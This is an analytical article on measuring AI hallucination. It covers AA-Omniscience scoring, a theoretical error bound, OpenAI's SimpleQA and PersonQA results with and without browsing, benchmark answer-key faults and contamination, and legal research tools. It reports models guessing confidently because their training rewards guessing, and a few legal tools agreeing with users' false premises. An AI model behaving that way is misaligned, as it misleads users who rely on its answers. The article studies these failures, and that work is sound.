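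The net score helps distinguish the two kinds of abstention, because random abstention would have halved Fable 5.1's score from 46 to 23. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's successor to Argon, has the highest net score on the leaderboard, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and under 5% incorrectly. Compared with Fable 5.1, it gave about 9 percentage points fewer correct answers and about 17 fewer false ones. If Fable 5.1 had withheld answers at random, it would have lost three correct answers for each false one it avoided. Unless Carbon simply knows different things, it must be fairly good at withholding the answers that would have been wrong.

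### Why memory fails on rare facts

Answering these questions depends on memory in a way that summarizing doesn't. Among models whose parameter counts are public, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Retaining more facts doesn't by itself make a larger model better at declining to answer when it lacks one.

Models mostly lack rare facts. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training data, while an obscure person's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues used this to derive a lower bound based on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the data contain ten statements of birthdays, five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two unknown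 people. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, rather than 50%, because the denominator counts the ten statements and not the four people.

Facts seen only once help predict errors because of a result that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements appear only once, then about a fifth of future birthday questions should concern people whose birthday the model has never seen, so it has no information to base an answer on.

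In full, the theorem holds that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With sr = 0.20, a billion examples and δ = 0, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.005, or about 19%. With ten million examples it falls to about 15%, and with 100,000 it is below zero, so it excludes no error rate. With many training examples and many possible wrong answers, the bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues show that an efficient, perfectly calibrated method can have an error rate barely above sr.

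The bound applies only if the correct answers are random and independent of each other, so that no pattern links one person's birthday to another's, and if the questions come up in the same proportions as in the training data. It is informative only if δ is small. Taking all the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the distribution it learned from. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large, because the text it learned from usually gives an answer.

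Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after the first stage of training, when developers fit the model to text, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve the fit. Later training to make the model behave as an assistant can break this calibration. The theorem therefore doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, and Argon's 4% is consistent with it. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise declined would never hallucinate.

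The result extends an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't cover questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, restates the earlier theorem as a hallucination rate roughly equal to the missing mass, which is the total probability of facts absent from the training data. It also states an assumption of the theorem, that every unseen statement is about equally likely to be true. Many AA-Omniscience questions violate this assumption, since a knowledgeable model can rule out, for example, most heating values for coal coke. The questions are also selected for difficulty, so they don't occur in the same proportions as in any training text. The theorem therefore explains why a model has gaps but can't predict its score on this test.

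### The price of a wrong answer

How a model responds when it doesn't know an answer depends partly on what its developers reward. Most benchmarks reward guessing, so Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help. They want the main benchmarks to change.

Artificial Analysis accepts the argument and deducts a point from a model's net score for each wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%. But the company doesn't state the threshold in the prompt, and tells models only that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A model could follow that instruction whether it answers at 60% confidence or only at 90%.

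The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to about 59. With a penalty of one point, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. Jackson and colleagues mention half a point as a possible future setting, which would put Fable 5.1 at about 57 and Carbon at about 56. At nine points, which suits a user who wants answers only when the model is 90% sure, Fable 5.1's score would fall to −130 while Carbon's would stay above zero.

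Anthropic's recent models have tended to attempt more questions. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in version 1, against 87.8% for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67.2%, up from Fable 5's 65.4%, and its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, correct and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, so the net score didn't change. Users who check every answer benefit from the extra correct ones, but those who check none are exposed to more false ones.

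Opus 5 made a similar move on better terms. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, its score was 7 points higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. (The exact level is doubtful. The accuracy of 61% and score of 37 that the leaderboard gave for Opus 5 at its maximum effort setting imply a rate of about 62%.)

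AA-Omniscience also counts toward the Intelligence Index, the average Artificial Analysis uses to rank models overall. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and the share of non-hallucinated responses (100% minus the hallucination rate) makes up another 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since models now get credit for "I don't know" in a widely used ranking. A model that declined every question would get 5 of the 15 available points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

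### Hard questions by selection

When the benchmark appeared, the highest accuracy was 39%. GPT-5.5 led a later edition of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard with 57%, and Fable 5.1 reached 67% in September 2026. A test becomes less useful as more of its questions are saturated, meaning almost every strong model gets them right. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors, leaving 3,000 questions.

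Removing easy questions from a test makes the same model score worse. Suppose a model gives 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 other responses to 100 questions. If 30 questions that it got right are removed, its share of right answers falls from 68% to 54%, its share of wrong answers rises from 22% to 31%, and its net score falls from 46 to 23. Its hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it stays at 69%, because the denominator excludes right answers. Selecting harder questions therefore inflates the more common kind of hallucination rate, which divides by all questions, while the Artificial Analysis definition gives some protection against this effect.

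The protection is incomplete because a filter that keeps questions models get wrong will also tend to keep questions with faulty reference answers. A model that confidently gives the true answer to one of these is counted as hallucinating, so correcting such questions should lower the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis says that most models scored lower on version 1.1, but Fable 5.1's net score rose from about 43 to 46. Corrected questions may be one reason. The new questions may also have suited it, and a different judge model now does the grading. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores between the versions.

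The difficulty of the questions also limits what the figures imply for everyday use. Fable 5.1 answers 22% of these questions wrongly because it doesn't know the answers to about a third of them. If it knew the answers to 95% of a set of ordinary questions and guessed just as readily on the rest, it would answer about 3.5% of the set wrongly.

### The objection that products can search

One objection to AA-Omniscience is that it forbids tools, so it measures a situation that users seldom meet. Many products built on these models can search the web, and a user who asks for the heating value of coal coke may get a figure from a page the model has just read. Artificial Analysis gave two answers to this objection, one about knowledge and one about restraint.

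Artificial Analysis argues in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that a model needs some knowledge to search well. For example, a programmer who asks about MCP almost certainly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model without that knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. This is a good reason to measure accuracy from memory, but it has little bearing on the hallucination rate.

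The second answer, from Jackson and colleagues, is that a model that can't tell which questions it can answer from memory will search when it doesn't need to and answer from memory when it should search. They suggest that a small model such as Haiku 4.5, which has limited knowledge but often declines to answer when it lacks the facts, may suit a system that sends the questions the model can't answer to a search tool. The prompt fits this reading, since it invites the model to say that it needs tools. On this reading, forbidding tools is useful because, with search switched on, a good result could come either from a model that identified the gaps in its knowledge or from one that looks everything up.

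That makes AA-Omniscience a reasonable test of one component, with two reservations. First, the hallucination rate measures what a model does when it lacks an answer, which depends on its policy as well as its self-knowledge. A model may detect that it is unsure and still guess because its training rewarded guessing. Second, the benchmark has no search tool, so it can't show whether a model that guesses would have used one. Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 70% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, but with a search tool it might have looked up most of them.

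## The same questions with browsing off and on: OpenAI's PersonQA and SimpleQA results

OpenAI has tested o3 on the same two sets of factual questions with and without a web browser. The closed-book results are in its April 2025 o3 card, and the browsing results are in its July 2025 ChatGPT agent card. Because the named model and the questions are the same, this is the nearest thing to a controlled test of how a search tool changes a hallucination rate.

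| o3 | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, browsing off | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA, browsing on | 96.6% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| SimpleQA, browsing off | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA, browsing on | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0% |

OpenAI wrote in a note beside the July figures that they were better than those in the o3 card because the earlier figures reflected performance without browsing. ChatGPT agent, the product that the July card describes, can always browse, so OpenAI compared it with a version of o3 that could browse too.

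With browsing on, the hallucination rate fell by a factor of about 14 on PersonQA and 11 on SimpleQA. Under the rough error model given earlier, the search must have found the answers to at least 91% of the SimpleQA questions, close to the 92.5% for PersonQA. OpenAI describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but the percentages only make sense as shares of all questions. For example, the older model o1 got 47% of PersonQA right and 16% wrong in April, and presumably declined to answer the other 37%.

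### The two question sets

PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test built from publicly available facts about people. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) adds that the facts fall into 18 categories. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in April 2025 that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details.

SimpleQA is public and much better documented. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI built it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A human annotator wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and linked a page that supported the answer. The annotator then read four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to drop the question unless at least one reply was wrong. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the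 first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. This left 4,326 questions, all answerable by the end of 2023.

A ChatGPT model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

As with AA-Omniscience, selecting hard questions raises the closed-book hallucination rate. It affects the browsing rate less, because a fact that GPT-4 could not recall may appear in the first line of a Wikipedia article. The 46-point drop on SimpleQA would therefore be smaller on everyday questions, where the model makes fewer closed-book errors for browsing to correct.

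### Other differences between the two runs

The April and July runs may differ in more than browser access. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models and may vary slightly from the launch figures. Without web access, o3 got 54% of SimpleQA right and 46% wrong in the card, compared with 49% and 51% in April. The hallucination rate of o4-mini, a smaller model, fell from 79% to 75%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google, reports a score of about 50% for o3 without tools on the original questions.

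PersonQA figures have also changed. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that o1 got 55% right and 20% wrong, but in April it reported 47% and 16%. The model, the prompt, the grader or the answer key could have changed, and OpenAI does not say which.

None of these shifts exceeds eight points, while browsing cut the hallucination rate by 31 points on PersonQA and 46 on SimpleQA. Even the two SimpleQA results closest in time were 4.6% with browsing in July and 46% without it in August. Browsing very likely accounts for most of the gap, but the factors of 14 and 11 are rough estimates.

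On PersonQA in February, OpenAI's deep research, a research agent that could also browse and was powered by an early version of o3, got 86% right and 13% wrong. OpenAI found that the 13% was too high because parts of the answer key were out of date. For instance, deep research might correctly list more children for a well-known person than the key did. By July, the rate for o3 with browsing was 2.4%. The improvement could be due to a better model or a corrected key. If OpenAI corrected the key after April, some of the drop from 33% to 2.4% came from the correction. This problem affects SimpleQA less because its annotators had to choose questions whose answers don't change.

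### Finding the answer instead of recalling it

SimpleQA tests whether a model has retained a fact when browsing is off, and whether it can find a page with the fact and read it correctly when browsing is on. That page will often be one the annotators used. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and Haas and colleagues note that the information behind such niche questions may exist on very few websites.

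The browsing score therefore partly measures agreement with particular pages. If Wikipedia gives a wrong date and the annotators copied it, a model that copies it too gets the point. When the reference answer and the model's reply come from the same page, SimpleQA works more like a search followed by a faithfulness test than like a factuality test, even though the grader compares the reply with the reference answer and not with the page.

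In the July card, OpenAI treats browsing as appropriate for the hallucination tests because users of ChatGPT agent always have it. In tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI calls browsing a source of contamination, because a model that finds a solution online can score well without working through the problem. Both choices are reasonable. A user who wants a footballer's date of birth has no reason to care whether the model remembered it. But o3's 95.4% doesn't show that o3 knows more than it did in April or has become better at noticing what it doesn't know. Haas and colleagues found near-perfect performance on their cleaned-up version of SimpleQA when they enabled tools, and concluded that the benchmark should be used only to test memory.

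Memory also affects how well a model searches. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes LiveBrowseComp, a 2026 test by Fan and colleagues that asks only about facts from the previous 90 days. It follows the design of BrowseComp, an older test of hard-to-find facts. People solved about as many tasks on LiveBrowseComp as on BrowseComp, but models with tools scored about 25 to 40 points lower on LiveBrowseComp. Every model could answer fewer than 2% of the new questions from memory. On the older questions, it seems a model can often start from an answer it half remembers and use the web to confirm it.

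Every SimpleQA question was answerable by the end of 2023, so o3's training data may have included many of the answers. The 4.6% figure therefore probably understates how often o3 would be wrong about last month's news.

### Faults in the answer key

Wei and colleagues checked their reference answers by giving 1,000 of the questions to a third annotator. The grader marked 944 answers correct and 56 wrong. Of those 56, 15 were actually correct, seven were incomplete, and six contradicted the source the annotator had cited. The remaining 28 were due to faults in the questions or reference answers, so the team put the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't specify driving or flying distance. Others had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

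The test's 3% fault rate hardly matters when o3 gets 51% of questions wrong without browsing, but it could account for more than half of the 4.6% counted as hallucinations with browsing. If o3 was marked wrong on every faulty question, 2.8 of those 4.6 percentage points would come from faults in the key, and its real error rate would be about 1.8%. That is the extreme case, since o3 may often have given the key's answer even when the key was doubtful. The third annotator was graded at 94.4%, a point below o3's 95.4%, so the test also has little room left to measure improvement in models that browse.

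ChatGPT agent got 91.4% of SimpleQA right and 7.9% wrong, worse than o3 with browsing, although OpenAI describes the agent's research as more thorough. When OpenAI's staff manually reviewed the lower score, they found cases where the agent had discovered potential flaws in the answer key that o3 had not noticed, including places where Wikipedia may be inaccurate. A model that relies on Wikipedia can therefore score higher than one that checks Wikipedia's claims.

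OpenAI doesn't say how many such cases there were, and the 3.3-point difference in hallucination rates amounts to about 143 questions. The agent also did worse on PersonQA, with 4.3% wrong against 2.4%, which OpenAI doesn't explain. Faults in the key are probably only part of the reason.

Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions to make a cleaner test. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded) and reduced the share of questions about dates. Then they compared the reference answers with the cited pages and with the output of models that could search. They dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%, mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. This is four times the original estimate of 3%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the team had already favored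 questions that three leading models all got wrong, and faulty questions are more likely to pass that filter.

Haas and colleagues also relaxed the grading of numbers. The original grader had marked an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578. They set a range of acceptable answers for such questions. That change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

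### Copies of the test on the web

A model with a browser may also find the test itself. To check for this, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, logged every page that three Perplexity search agents retrieved. They then searched the logs for copies of the test on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. For SimpleQA, the agents retrieved such a copy on 43 to 52 of the 4,326 questions, or about 1%.

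Two of the agents answered all of those questions correctly, about seven points better than they did on the rest. Even if the copies caused the whole difference, they would raise the overall score by less than 0.1 points, because those questions made up only 1.2% of the total. Han and colleagues also tried the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because they couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

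In another experiment, the researchers restricted the Perplexity agents to pages dated before SimpleQA's release, when no copy of the test could have been online. Scores fell somewhat but stayed well above those without search, so most of the benefit of browsing on SimpleQA seems to come from ordinary pages about the subject. However, the filter relies on the dates that pages carry, so some newer pages may have got through.

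Answers to some other tests leak far more often. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched beyond Hugging Face for leaks from six medical question sets. For MedMCQA, which is drawn from medical exams, an agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from the web. Across the six sets, leaks raised scores by up to about four percentage points. SimpleQA probably leaks less, because OpenAI's annotators wrote its questions for the test, whereas exam questions circulate on revision sites and forums. But Han and colleagues counted only copies on Hugging Face, so their 1% figure could leave out copies elsewhere.

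### How much a model has to gain

How far browsing can lower a model's hallucination rate depends on how readily the model guesses from memory. On PersonQA without browsing, o3's share of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, but its share of wrong answers was also 17 points higher. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, but says the cause needs more research. Browsing could have lowered o1's hallucination rate by at most 16 points, about half the drop for o3, even though o1 answered fewer questions correctly from memory.

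Claude Opus 4 is a more extreme case. In tests without tools by Haas and colleagues, it attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 19.2% of all questions right, so it answered about 16% wrong, compared with about 48% for o3. If tools brought both models close to perfect scores, o3's hallucination rate would fall three times as much as Opus 4's, but Opus 4's accuracy would rise more, by about 80 points compared with about 48 for o3.

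Declining to answer more often also lowers the hallucination rate, as it does on AA-Omniscience. In OpenAI's August results for SimpleQA without web access, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The hallucination rate fell by 49 points, more than it did when o3 was given browsing. The two improvements differ in their effect on accuracy, which fell slightly in the newer model but rose from 49% to 95.4% when o3 could browse.

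### Long answers

Each SimpleQA question has one fact as its answer, but people often ask chatbots for an explanation or an overview. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI therefore also tested long answers, using prompts from two public benchmarks. The LongFact prompts are requests for detailed accounts of broad concepts (LongFact-Concepts) or of specific things such as people and places (LongFact-Objects). The FActScore prompts are requests for biographies of notable people.

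OpenAI used o3 to judge answers in two steps. First, o3 listed all the factual claims in an answer that were relevant to the prompt. Then it took the claims in batches of ten, checked each one with its browsing tool, and marked it true, false or unsure. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong, so it has a different denominator from the SimpleQA rate.

With browsing off, OpenAI found errors in 24.2% of the claims in o3's biographies. With browsing on, OpenAI found them in 5.7%. The full results for the five models tested both ways are:

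| Model | Concepts, off | Concepts, on | Objects, off | Objects, on | FActScore, off | FActScore, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 5.1% | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 3.1% | 9.6% | 4.1% | 37.7% | 5.1% |

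OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) has a second set of figures for the same models and prompts without tools. They differ from the browsing-off columns by up to about one percentage point, which gives a rough idea of how much the rates vary between runs. o4-mini's apparent rise on concepts, from 2.3% to 3.1%, is within that range, and its rate without tools in the second set was 3.0%.

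Browsing helped most with biographies, which need more rare facts, such as dates and job titles, than explanations of broad concepts. It also made up for o4-mini's weaker memory. Without browsing, o4-mini made many more errors in biographies than o3, but with browsing it made slightly fewer.

The errors that remain with browsing on depend more on the model than on the topic. For o3, the error rate is between 4.5% and 5.7% on all three sets of prompts, and for gpt-5-thinking it is between 0.7% and 1.0%. If failed searches caused most of these errors, the rate should be noticeably higher on obscure subjects than on familiar ones. More likely, o3 misreads pages or adds details it hasn't looked up, and gpt-5-thinking does so less often.

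On all three sets, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors per claim from memory than o3 did with a browser. So a model with browsing can have a higher error rate than a different model without it, even when the prompts and the judge are the same.

The table's closed-book rate for gpt-5-thinking is not directly comparable to the model's result on SimpleQA, where it got 40% of the questions wrong without web access, because in a long answer the model chooses which claims to make. It can write about a scientist's main discovery and leave out the year of her second marriage, while SimpleQA may ask for that year. SimpleQA's annotators also looked for questions that models got wrong.

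The judge adds some uncertainty, particularly for rates near 1%. Since o3 checks claims on the same web that the tested models browse, it may accept an error that both found on the same page. OpenAI did not report a human check of this judge, but it did check a similar judge with web access that it used on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. People agreed with that judge on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people had. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with an error rate of 1%, unless the sample contained unusually many doubtful claims.

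### Later system cards

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported results for long answers both with and without web access, but it gave SimpleQA results only without web access and left PersonQA out of the section on hallucinations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, gives a single SimpleQA hallucination rate for each of two versions of GPT-5, 49% and 52%. These are close to the 47% OpenAI reported in August for gpt-5-main, the version that answers without extended reasoning, when it had no web access. The October rates are therefore probably closed-book too, and the right comparison for them is o3's 46% from August, not its 4.6% from July.

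## Legal questions with and without a case-law database

With a browser, o3 answered more than 95% of the questions correctly in both of OpenAI's tests of short facts. Commercial legal research tools, which search a database of legal texts before they answer, did much worse in 2024. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that three such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries about US law, while GPT-4, answering from memory, hallucinated on 43% of the same queries. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, reported a rate of 58% for GPT-4.

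Comparing the 58% with the 17% overstates the benefit of retrieval, because the two teams asked different questions. The models are long out of date, so the figures no longer describe what a lawyer can buy, but they are a good example of how the effect of different questions can be mistaken for the effect of retrieval.

### Court cases from memory

Dahl and colleagues drew random samples of 5,000 published cases each from the US federal district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. They wrote 14 kinds of question about these cases and put them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 in a closed-book test of more than 800,000 queries.

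Nine kinds of question have an answer on record, such as who wrote the majority opinion, whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court, and in which year the Supreme Court overruled the case. The team compared each reply with the record. A wrong answer counted as a hallucination and an abstention did not, though abstentions were rare and stayed in the denominator. Over these questions together, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. (Magesh and colleagues later quoted the range as 58% to 82%.)

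The other five kinds are open-ended. One asks for a case's central holding, the legal rule that the decision establishes. These questions had no answer key, so the team asked each one twice, at a setting that makes a model's replies vary, and had GPT-4 check whether the replies contradicted each other. Contradictory replies can't both be true, so the share of contradictions is a minimum for the hallucination rate. For central holdings, it was at least 63%. The method misses mistakes that a model repeats. For example, GPT-4 tended to say that a lawsuit ended with the Supreme Court's decision, but many cases go back to a lower court.

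The 58% depends heavily on how the team chose its cases. Random sampling brings in thousands of decisions that few people have discussed, so many questions concern rare facts. Error rates were highest for district court cases and lowest for Supreme Court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, they fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth, as measured by citations. A sample weighted toward famous cases would have given a lower figure for the same model.

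### 202 queries for four systems

Magesh and colleagues wanted questions that a lawyer might bring to a research tool. They wrote or adapted 162 and took 40 unchanged from a bar exam course and an existing benchmark. The 202 queries fall into four groups:

- *General legal research (80):* questions about doctrine, holdings and bar exam problems.
- *Jurisdiction or time (70):* questions on which courts in different regions disagree, or on which the law has recently changed.
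- *False premise (22):* questions that assume something untrue. One asks for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.
- *Factual recall (30):* questions such as who wrote a given opinion.

Only the last group closely resembles the questions with recorded answers in the earlier study. The team registered the queries publicly before the main test, so nobody could pick them afterwards to make the tools look bad.

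They then pasted each query into Lexis+ AI, from the legal publisher LexisNexis, and into two products from Thomson Reuters. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides written by the company's lawyers. GPT-4 received the queries without access to a database.

People with legal training graded every response by hand. Another grader labelled 48 responses without seeing the first labels and agreed on 85% of them. A response counted as accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. It counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said.

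The published text shows GPT-4's result as a bar in a chart but gives no number. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports it as 43%. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
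| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no database | not stated | not stated | 43% | at least 43% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate for different reasons. Lexis+ AI answered most queries well, whereas Ask Practical Law AI left most of them without a complete answer. Among complete responses, only those from Lexis+ AI were clearly better than GPT-4's. Magesh and colleagues likewise conclude that the answers the two Thomson Reuters products did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

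With 202 queries, sampling error alone gives each hallucination rate a margin of five to seven percentage points either way. Lexis+ AI's lead over GPT-4 is far larger than that margin. Westlaw's 10-point lead is only just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

### How much of the gap comes from retrieval

The two GPT-4 results make it possible to split the apparent benefit of retrieval into two parts.

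| GPT-4's rate from memory | Lexis+ AI (17%) | Westlaw (33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 58%, on the questions in *Large Legal Fictions* | 41 points lower | 25 points lower |
| 43%, on the same 202 queries as the tools | 26 points lower | 10 points lower |
| Part of the gap that retrieval can't explain | 15 points | 15 points |

GPT-4 had no database in either study, so retrieval can't explain the drop in its hallucination rate from 58% to 43%. Comparing Lexis+ AI with the 58% figure instead of the 43% figure would overstate the benefit of its search by 15 percentage points. For Westlaw, those 15 points are more than half of the apparent gain.

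The 15 points are the net effect of changing the questions and several other things. Magesh and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4, which may have lowered the rate. They also counted wrong citations as hallucinations and told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", both of which probably raised it.

The comparison within the second study uses the same queries and grading rules throughout, but it doesn't fully isolate retrieval either. Westlaw's product appears to run on GPT-4, but outsiders don't know which version or what instructions it receives. LexisNexis publishes little about the system behind Lexis+ AI. Only GPT-4 received the instruction not to hedge, and the commercial tools were free to decline. The 26- and 10-point differences therefore measure the effect of using a whole product instead of a bare model.

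The size of the effect would also depend on the questions. A database that lists the author of every opinion should almost eliminate errors about authors, and Dahl and colleagues expected tools with databases to solve or at least mask such errors soon. If Lexis+ AI had been given the earlier study's questions, the gap might have been much wider than 26 points. When a question requires weighing several conflicting decisions, the tool must still weigh them correctly after finding the documents.

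Answer length accounts for some of the difference between the tools. As with Vectara's summaries, a longer answer has more room for errors, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words with the same risk of error per word, its hallucination rate would have been about 26% instead of 17%, closing a little over half of the gap to Westlaw.

### True answers with the wrong source

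Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded if it is true but cites a source that doesn't support it. In their example, a tool is asked whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Source cited | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes | None | Incomplete |
| Yes | *Miranda v. Arizona*, on the rights of suspects under police questioning | Hallucinated (misgrounded) |
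| No | Any or none | Hallucinated (incorrect) |

The first three answers would pass a test of factuality alone. The stricter rule makes sense in law because a lawyer needs an authority to put before a judge, and a citation to the wrong case wastes time or does more serious harm. Under this rule, a tool can score better by leaving out a citation than by giving a bad one.

The rule also differs from an ordinary faithfulness test. Suppose a tool answers a question about Ohio law by retrieving a Texas decision and summarizing it perfectly. A faithfulness grader given the Texas decision would pass the summary. Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded or incorrect, because they judge the search and the writing together and require the source to govern the question.

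The companies had used "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning only that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It cited a real case by a different judge, so the citation met the advertised standard. They point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every query would never hallucinate by that standard.

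### How searches fail in law

A law library deliberately keeps decisions that later courts have overruled and statutes that courts have struck down, and much of what it holds is binding only in one state or region. Most retrieval tests, by contrast, are built on the assumption that the documents in the collection are true and apply to the question.

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these with the answers and suggest likely causes for each hallucination.

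Search systems usually rank documents by how closely their text resembles the query. Lexis+ AI was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, but it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. For a bar exam question in which an airline asks a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved guides to motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The tool would have had to identify negligence as the underlying issue before searching.

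Lexis+ AI sometimes relied on the wrong law or court. Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it described a case about deadlines in the tax court. Asked about employment law in the Eleventh Circuit, one of the regional courts of appeals, it called the standard unsettled, citing older lower-court rulings that conflicted with the circuit's own most recent decision.

**Overruled cases.** Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.*, a California decision on searching a driver's car for identification, as good law. It cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but that case overruled *Arturo D.* Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without a citation. The researchers suspect that it wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw's own system flags as bad law. This would leave the incorrect rule in the answer but remove the citation that could have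 alerted the reader.

Tools also misread relevant documents. Westlaw's product stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, it presented a company's promise to its users as the court's own promise, when the court was only describing it.

The team recorded how often each cause contributed to a hallucination. One hallucination can have several causes. The figures in brackets are rough shares of all queries, calculated by multiplying each cause's share of a tool's hallucinations by that tool's hallucination rate.

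| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% (8%) | 20% (7%) | 34% (6%) |
| Source did not apply | 38% (6%) | 23% (8%) | 34% (6%) |
| Error in reasoning or reading | 28% (5%) | 61% (20%) | 49% (8%) |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6% (1%) | 0% (0%) | 3% (under 1%) |

Poor searches look like the main problem for Lexis+ AI and a minor one for Westlaw, but as a share of all queries they caused hallucinations about equally often in the two tools. Westlaw's rate was higher because its product made about four times as many errors with the material it had found. A better search engine would therefore have helped it less than a better reader. (These are informed guesses about closed products. The researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved, but not which passages the model received.)

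### The vendors' objections

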